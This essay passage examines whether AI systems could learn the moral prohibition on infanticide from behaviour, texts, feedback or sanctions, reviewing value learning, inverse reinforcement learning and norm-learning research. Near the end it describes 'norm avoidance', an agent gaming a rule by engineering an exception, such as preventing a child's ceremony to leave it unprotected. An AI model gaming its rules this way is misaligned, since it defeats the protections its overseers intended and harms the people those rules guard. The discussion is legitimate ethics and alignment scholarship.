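Yudkowsky is addressing people who think morality exists outside human beings, as if carved on a stone tablet in the structure of the universe. He asks why we should obey the tablet if we found it and read an instruction to kill. He suggests asking ourselves what we would have wanted the tablet to say, and then perhaps just doing that. He argues that most of us would pull a child off a railway line without first needing proof that some outside authority required it.

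A realist can reply that moral truths aren't orders. If killing a baby were right, something about the situation would have to make it right, and the question of what we would do if it were right doesn't specify what that could be. It may be like asking what we would do if 7 turned out to be even. The question is a successful objection to the view that an authority's command is enough by itself to make an act right.

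People can be quite willing to accept such a command. In 1966 the psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 Israeli schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua at Jericho, in which the Israelites kill everyone in the city, young and old. When asked whether the Israelites had acted rightly, 66% of the children approved and 26% totally disapproved. Another 168 children read the same story set in ancient China, with a General Lin in place of Joshua, and only 7% approved. Joshua was also a hero of the children's own people, so loyalty may explain the difference as well as religion does.

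Yudkowsky's advice to ask what one would like to find on the tablet is sound only for someone who already has decent wishes. One of his aliens would choose a command to eat children. An uninformed agent with no feelings about babies might choose no command at all.

### What biology has to supply

Arabella Buckley, a science writer who knew both Darwin and Cobbe, suggested why humans and bees might differ. According to Stone, she thought that ants care for their nestmates more as parts of the community than as individuals, whereas vertebrates' concern for others grows out of the feelings between parents and their young. Humans would therefore resist sacrificing a brother for the group. Female infanticide shows that this resistance often fails. But Buckley identified something the prohibition seems to need, adults' attachment to particular infants.

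Parents are more likely to become attached to their young when they have few and must look after each one for a long time. A cod lays millions of eggs and leaves them. If cod became intelligent, they could hardly grieve for each lost egg, and they could not carry out a duty to save them all.

Who has children also matters. Two human fathers can each gain by agreeing to leave the other's baby alone. Most worker bees never lay eggs, so they have no young of their own to protect by such an agreement. A honeybee queen usually mates with a dozen or more males, which makes most workers half-sisters. A worker's relatedness, in Hamilton's sense, is 1/4 to a son of the queen but only 1/8 to a half-sister's son. Selection can therefore favour workers that eat one another's eggs and rear the queen's.

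| | Honeybees | Yudkowsky's aliens | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has young | The queen and a few males, with rare exceptions | Adults generally | Most adults |
| How many | Many thousands per queen | Far more than the ancestors could feed | Few |
| Who rears them | Their sisters | The tribe | Mothers, with help from relatives and others |
| When killing some of them helped the group | Regularly | Regularly, among the ancestors | Mainly when food or help was short |

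Humans therefore meet most of the conditions for some protection of infants, but the last row makes that protection uncertain in hard times. An untaught society is more likely to protect all its newborns if it has enough food, can limit births in other ways, and includes people willing to rear a child whose mother can't. These conditions also depend on how people organise their lives, so a society could gain or lose them without any change in human nature.

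Darwin came close to stating the minimum rules a social species needs to survive. In an 1874 letter, which the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, he wrote that social animals may be said to have an obligation "not habitually to kill each other", and mothers to protect their offspring, because the species could not otherwise live in society. Darwin's own example of bees suggests that even these rules are more than a society needs. Bees live in one of the most elaborate societies in nature and regularly kill their brothers, but a hive can last as long as it rears enough workers and a queen to replace the old one.

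## What a learning system could infer from human evidence

An AI system has no ancestors whose young needed care, so natural selection has not given it any feelings about babies. Its designers could try to write down human values for it, but nobody has managed to list them all. With value learning, the system would instead infer those values from people's behaviour, writing, or feedback on what it does.

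### Behaviour, texts and feedback

A system that only watches people is the closest of these learners to an uninformed agent. It sees women feed their babies, and nobody tells it that they must. But it does not start from nothing, because its designers have to decide in advance how it should infer people's values from their behavior.

A system trained on human writing has already inherited moral precepts, so it is uninformed at most in the sense that nobody has told it which to follow. Its training texts may include the *Didache*, the Qur'an, modern criminal codes and criticism of Tooley's defence of infanticide. If it answers no when asked whether a parent may kill a newborn, it may only be repeating what most writers would have said.

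Developers of language models usually also have people rate the model's answers, then train it to make highly rated answers more likely. A rater who marks down an answer that condones infanticide teaches the model much as an aunt teaches a boy when she gasps at the way he picks up his sister. The model is then no longer uninformed about the subjects the raters have covered. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that good conduct learned this way may not carry over to new environments, and that the only justification available for the model's decisions is that they maximised its reward.

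### Inferring what people want from what they do

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a system a reward function, which scores its actions, and the system learns by trial and error how to earn a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes how someone acts and looks for a reward function that would explain their behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000. If a woman carries her baby to a distant well every day, even though she would get there faster alone, the system might infer that she values the baby's safety more than the time she loses.

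Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse two difficulties with inferring people's aims from their behaviour. First, different aims can lead to the same behaviour. The woman may love the baby, or she may want someone to support her in old age. Second, the system needs a model of how people turn their aims into actions. Most methods assume that people do what best serves their aims, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as caring too much about the next hour. A system that ignored this might watch a panicking teenager kill her newborn and conclude that she had always wanted it dead.

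Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could learn if it did not know how rational people are. They described a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

The system observes only a person's behavior, π. Suppose it observes a father who always pulls his baby away from the fire. Each row of this table gives an explanation that fits everything he does.

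| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| The baby to be safe | He does whatever best serves his aims |
| The baby to burn | He does whatever serves his aims worst |
| Nothing | He follows fixed habits, whatever his aims |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. More observation would not help the system choose between these explanations, because they all make the same predictions about everything the father will ever do.

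Choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. To get from the loving father to the one who wants the baby to burn and always fails, a programmer only has to put a minus sign in front of both R and p. The father with fixed habits is also simple to describe, because the program needs little more than a list of what he does. A realistic explanation would have to specify which of his actions were mistakes and how bad they were, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last point as a conjecture, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

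People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what counts as a mistake. They argue that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. A designer could build the same assumptions into a system, which would then quickly dismiss the idea that the father wants his baby to burn. But the system would have inherited those assumptions from us before it observed anyone.

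Later researchers have tried to reduce the problem. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues had a system learn people's typical mistakes from data in one step and their aims in another, but they ran into serious practical difficulties. In 2021 Chan and colleagues confirmed that a wrong model of human choice can lead to large errors about what people want, and that better models reduce those errors. Skalse and Abate have since worked out how far people can depart from each of the standard models before a system draws false conclusions. They don't expect anyone to build a model without errors.

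Skalse and Abate also cite a 2020 finding by Rachel Freedman and colleagues that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. In a case of infanticide, a system that wrongly assumes a starving mother could have given her newborn to another family will conclude that she didn't care whether the baby lived.

### Why the prohibition is hard to see

Even a system that knew exactly what everyone wanted would not yet know whether they had a norm against killing infants. In a village where all the parents dote on their children, for example, people may never have needed one.

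Suppose a system is considering whether the people of a village forbid killing infants or simply don't want to kill them. It can use Bayes' rule to update its odds between these hypotheses, multiplying them by how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. To use invented numbers, suppose it expects ten killings per 10,000 births if the village has a norm against killing infants, and eleven if it doesn't.

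| What the system observes | Probability if there is a norm | Probability if there is none | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 births and no killing | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.1 to 1 in favour of a norm |
| After a killing, neighbours punish the killer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 in favour |
| After a killing they know about, neighbours do nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 against |

If the system started with equal probabilities for the hypotheses, one punished killing would raise the probability of a norm to about 90%, compared with only about 52% after a thousand peaceful births.

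When parents kill a newborn, they usually do so in private, so a system should be slow to conclude from a lack of punishment that a people allows it. Suppose the system can see every killing but the neighbours find out about only one in five. The probability that someone punishes a killing is then 0.18 with a norm against it and 0.02 without one, so a punished case still multiplies the odds of a norm by 9. But the probability that a killing goes unpunished is 0.82 with a norm and 0.98 without one, so an unpunished case divides those odds by only about 1.2.

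A punished killing may also reveal little about how far the rule extends. If the villagers punish a stranger who killed a family's baby, their rule may forbid killing any infant, or only killing someone else's. Both rules predict the punishment equally well. To tell them apart, the system has to see how the villagers treat a mother who killed her own unwanted newborn, which is the case they are least likely to discover.

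The form of a punishment can help a system infer what the punishment is for. A fine paid to the child's father looks like compensation for his loss, but neighbours who shun a father for killing his own child can't be compensating him. A system would need to know a lot about human life to recognise this difference, or even to recognise shunning as a punishment.

### Learning rules from compliance and punishment

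Researchers have built artificial agents that learn norms in roughly this way. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let every agent in a simulated group see whenever one punished another. Each agent learned to predict what the group would disapprove of, and had a built-in motive to punish the same things. Patterns of punishment that arose by chance then spread through the group and became norms. Many of these norms helped the agents cooperate, but Vinitsky and colleagues stress that norms learned this way need not be beneficial. If a group punished parents for keeping twins, agents like these could learn that rule as easily as they could learn a rule against killing twins.

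Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, had an agent learn norms without any punishments. It watched three experienced agents gather apples and clean a river for 300 steps, and assumed that they shared some norms and mostly obeyed them. It considered 68 possible rules, five of which were in force. When an agent passed up an apple it could easily have taken, the learner became more confident that a rule forbade taking it.

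On average, the learner found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. It ended up with roughly four correct rules and nine false ones. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones. Others came from what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the learner inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The agents never did so because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. A system watching the village of doting parents could make the same mistake and infer a prohibition on killing infants that nobody there has ever thought of.

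The learner also made the opposite mistake of doubting a rule that did exist. The rule required farmers to pay the agents who cleaned the river, but farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this rule an average probability of only 0.4. Similarly, a system that observed a people during a famine might conclude that they saw no duty to rear their children, when they believed in the duty but couldn't fulfil it.

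In another experiment, old agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties that applied to a single role, such as cleaning the river, tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps. Newcomers had few agents in each role to watch, and those agents sometimes gave up on a duty halfway through. The full prohibition on killing infants covers deliberate neglect, so it includes a duty to feed them. In a small group, there may be few parents for others to learn that duty from. Unlike these agents, however, human parents can explain the duty and neighbours can enforce it.

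Oldenburg and Tan also started some groups with no norms at all. The agents tried out rules, treated one another's behaviour as evidence and came to agree on several rules, many of which served no purpose. This is closer to an untaught society, but the researchers had given the agents a list of possible rules and a motive to obey any rule they believed in. The list included no rule about infants, so the agents could not have arrived at one.

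### Learning whom to care about

A child may learn how much other people matter before learning any particular rule. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposed a mathematical model of this kind of learning, in which a person's morality is represented by the weights they give to the welfare of others, such as relatives, members of the same group and strangers. If a woman gives up three units of her own welfare so that her sister's baby gains ten, an observer can infer that she values the baby's welfare at least 0.3 times as much as her own. After seeing several such choices, the observer can estimate how she weighs the welfare of nephews and nieces in general, including ones not yet born.

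In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, learners adjust their own weights in two ways. Through external alignment, they move towards the values of people they care about. Through internal alignment, they change their general principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. An Athenian girl might learn from her parents that a newborn counts for little before its hearth ceremony. If she then grew fond of a two-day-old cousin, she could treat the cousin as an exception or give more weight to all newborns. Internal alignment favours the more general change.

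Attachment to one baby could plausibly become concern for many in this way, which could explain how somebody first came to object to exposure. It doesn't fully solve the moralization problem, because the girl could care about every newborn without thinking that her neighbours must too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also assume that people are born with the capacity and inclination to give others' welfare some weight. In their model, a learner that started by giving no weight to anyone else's welfare, and cared about nobody whose values it might adopt, would have no reason to change.

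### Language models as newcomers

Language models learn many human norms in training, so researchers have to invent a norm to test whether models can learn a new one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, wrote 50 arbitrary norms for simulated places such as cafés and shops. Some forbade agents to use a certain door, while others required them to queue in a zigzag. A model controlled a newcomer among agents that already followed the norm, although at least one of them broke it in every trial. Any agent that broke the norm got a red cross for one step. After 200 steps, the model had to complete errands in new situations without breaking the norm.

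Li and colleagues tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on errands designed so that an agent taking the shortest route would always break the rule. The best model succeeded in 55.3% of the tests, so it must have learned something. But the models learned mainly from their own punishments and made little use of what happened to others. Further training on such tasks did not help much with this.

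That weakness would be very serious for a norm against killing. An agent can safely find out which door to use by trying one and getting a red cross. But if it is to find out that killing infants is prohibited before it harms anyone, it has to learn from what happens to people who kill, or from what people say.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in how language models learn a group's unstated norms. The researchers placed a small language model in a group discussing difficult exam questions. The other members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule about how to write, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. Models that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the 48 rules tested, but did better once the researchers added a separate component for working out and applying the group's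 norms.

In a further test, members of the group had habits that nobody enforced. The rule required a certain symbol, but members often added a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". One model's description of the rule included all four. Models that followed the real rule more reliably also copied more of the habits, and they continued when the researchers penalised unnecessary copying. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues argue that children do this because they take the actions for norms, and that they copy less when copying has a downside. A system with the models' weakness might watch a people who swaddle their babies and never kill them, and report that swaddling babies is as binding as not killing them.

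### The moral judgements of language models

Language models can learn the prohibition on killing infants from their training texts, which condemn infanticide again and again, so they don't need to learn it from red crosses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements, which often responded to dilemmas in ways that many people find intuitive. But most of the judgements came from educated crowd workers in the United States, so a system like this mainly learns what such people think.

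A model's judgements can also change with the language of the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' judgements match people's views well in some languages and poorly in others. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined which moral values, such as care or loyalty, predicted models' judgements in different languages. It found few links, which varied between languages, and little sign of a shared set of values behind them.

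When a model judges the same story differently in different languages, the differences probably don't all come from what speakers of those languages believe. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested whether models had absorbed each country's experience of its institutions, using 24 short stories in nine languages. In 15 of the stories, what seemed acceptable could depend on a country's institutions, for example on how corrupt they were, while in the other nine it should not. If the models had absorbed that experience, their ratings should have varied more between languages for the 15 stories, but they varied about as much for both sets.

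These results don't show that a model would judge infanticide differently in Greek and in English, since modern writers in nearly every language may agree on the prohibition. But if a model condemns infanticide in nine languages, we shouldn't count that as nine independent discoveries of the prohibition, because the model learned all nine languages from people who had themselves learned moral rules.

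### Athens and the present day

The scope of the rule a system inferred would depend heavily on whom it observed. In ancient Athens, it would have seen the city punish murder but allow families to expose some newborns, nearly always before the hearth ceremony held about a week after birth. It would probably have concluded that a child gained protection at about that age.

The system could not easily have told whether the ceremony or the child's age mattered. If every family held the ceremony on the seventh day, "protect children after the ceremony" and "protect children after seven days" would fit the evidence equally well. To tell the two rules apart, the system would need to see how people treated an eight-day-old whose ceremony was late. If its candidate rules had included a full prohibition on killing infants, it would have rejected that rule on this evidence.

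A system that learned from present-day texts would find a much broader rule, which protects infants from birth and binds their parents. If it also watched hospitals, it might see doctors and parents let some severely disabled newborns die. It would then have to decide whether the rule has an exception, whether people were breaking the rule, or whether they thought letting a baby die was different from killing it. People's explanations would help, but not everyone gives the same explanation.

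| Evidence | Rule the system would probably infer |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in ancient Athens | Nobody may kill a child its family has accepted |
| Present-day laws and moral writing | Nobody may kill any infant |
| Present-day writing and hospital practice | Nobody may kill any infant, but parents and doctors may sometimes let one die |

Combining texts from every period would not remove this dependence. Because of printing and the internet, far more modern writing exists than ancient writing, so a system that learned the most common view would learn the view of modern writers. The amount of writing supporting a view has no bearing on who is right about newborns.

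### Telling a norm from a mistake

Designers might hope that a system could recognise its teachers' mistakes and learn the rule they would accept after careful reflection. This is most promising where a rule depends on a false factual belief. For example, parents might kill a baby born with teeth because they think it is a witch. A system that knew there were no witches could infer that the parents would spare the baby if they knew this too. It would only need to assume that people want to act on true beliefs, which most people would readily accept.

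Mistakes are much harder to identify when better information would not change anyone's mind. Hilarion knew what would probably happen to a newborn girl if his wife cast her out. To decide whether he was making a mistake, the system would have to separate what he valued from how well he pursued it, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be done from behaviour alone. His letter doesn't settle the question either, because he gives no reason for keeping a boy but not a girl.

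The system could look at how people change their minds, but not every change is an improvement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument for one answer. They also cite research showing that people report different attitudes when asked the same questions in a different order. To work out what Hilarion would think on reflection, the system would have to decide which arguments to put to him and in what order.

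The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in history. Roman law once allowed the exposure of infants but later made killing them a capital crime. A system could interpret this as a society correcting an error, or as a new religion imposing its rules. It might find evidence for both, and even if it learned which cause was stronger, it still would not know whether the new law was better.

The system's modern teachers may also hold mistaken moral views. Someone who would let a disabled newborn die, but never a six-year-old with the same disability, might be persuaded that these views conflict. One person might respond by deciding to protect the newborn, while another might accept infanticide in more cases. The system could learn how many people made each choice, but it would need some further standard to conclude that either group had reasoned correctly.

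### Olson's norm-grounding problem

Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a system which learns morality entirely from data can be right only by luck. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day of its release in 2016. With better teachers, Tay might have posted kinder messages without having any more reason to post them. Similarly, if infanticide is wrong, a system trained on modern texts is lucky that their writers condemn it.

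Olson calls his solution norm grounding. An agent grounds a norm by justifying it with a moral first principle or with another norm it has already grounded. It might justify "do not leave newborns in the open" with "do not harm people". It could not justify "wear a suit to meetings" this way, so it would treat that rule as a local convention. An agent in Alexandria could then reject exposure while reporting that its neighbours permit it.

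He proposes a test based on the psychologists' distinction between moral and conventional rules. The tester first trains a system on ordinary moral judgements, then on the same judgements reversed, along with supposed exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". The system should revise its judgements about conventions but not about moral wrongs. It should also be able to trace its moral judgements back to first principles.

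This is a good test of whether a system merely repeats what it was last told, but a system can be consistent and still be wrong. If its first principle were "a family may decide which newborns to keep", it could use that principle to justify exposure and keep doing so however many modern texts it was given. It would fail the test only because the tester had labelled exposure as wrong.

Olson raises much the same objection himself. A system that accepts a principle because its designers put it there is still relying on their authority, as a believer may rely on God's. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on a particular society's outlook, but he takes the objection seriously and thinks researchers should look for ways to make agents more autonomous.

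Abstract principles also leave open the hardest question about infants, which is whether the principles cover them. An Athenian could have accepted "do not harm people" and denied that it covered a newborn before its ceremony. Olson acknowledges that working out what counts as harm takes a lot of knowledge of the world, but no such knowledge would end the dispute between Tooley and Marquis over newborns. The designers would have to settle that question in the principle itself or tell the system how to settle it.

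### What designers must supply

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that the behaviour of an agent trained by reinforcement learning counts as moral only relative to a moral standard separate from the agent's other goals. The most natural way to provide that standard, they say, is a separate reward function.

In a 2016 example by David Abel and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It gets a reward of 1 for baking if baking is right and 3 for killing if killing is right. It can also ask a companion which is right. Suppose it considers both equally likely, asking carries no penalty, and the wrong act earns nothing. The expected reward is then 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once, and 2 for asking first. So the agent learns to ask and then do whichever act the companion says is right, but if it couldn't ask, it would kill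 the three people.

Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the separate moral standard in this example, but object that the agent does the right thing only because it happens to maximise its expected reward. They also find the example's moral theory very odd, because it makes killing three people the best option in one of the two cases. An agent built this way would be only as good as its companion, so if it asked Hilarion what to do with a newborn girl, it would learn to cast her out.

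Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to train a Pac-Man agent on demonstrations in which the player avoided eating ghosts. The agent learned to give eating ghosts a strongly negative weight, about −0.97. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned weights mix the game's ordinary aims with the intended moral penalties, so there is no basis for calling the agent's restraint moral. A system that learned from parents who never kill their babies would have the same defect. It might avoid killing babies very reliably, but it could not tell whether killing them was wrong or just something parents don't want.

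Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead give an agent several values in a fixed order of importance. This makes it easier to say which moral consideration favours an action. But Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the importance of a consideration usually depends on the situation. If the order ranked feeding a newborn against feeding an older child, the agent would have to let whichever child ranked lower starve in a famine.

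None of these designs gives the agent an explanation of why an infant's death matters. Knoks and Slavkovik say that explaining why a fact is a moral reason requires a substantive moral theory, such as one based on consequences or dignity. Their framework includes a place for such a theory in the agent, but designers still have to choose the theory.

Designers could also write the rules directly. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes an agent that learns by trial and error under the supervision of advisers representing different people's norms. The advisers argue about whether a norm applies and tell the agent when it has broken one. This design makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it requires explicit norms, which people often have to write by hand. Alcaraz developed an algorithm to find the reasons for exceptions automatically.

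He also warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent games a norm instead of following it, for example by creating a situation where an exception applies. Suppose the designers had copied the Athenian rule and told an agent to protect every child after its hearth ceremony. If a child were a burden to the agent, it could prevent the ceremony and leave the child unprotected without breaking the rule.
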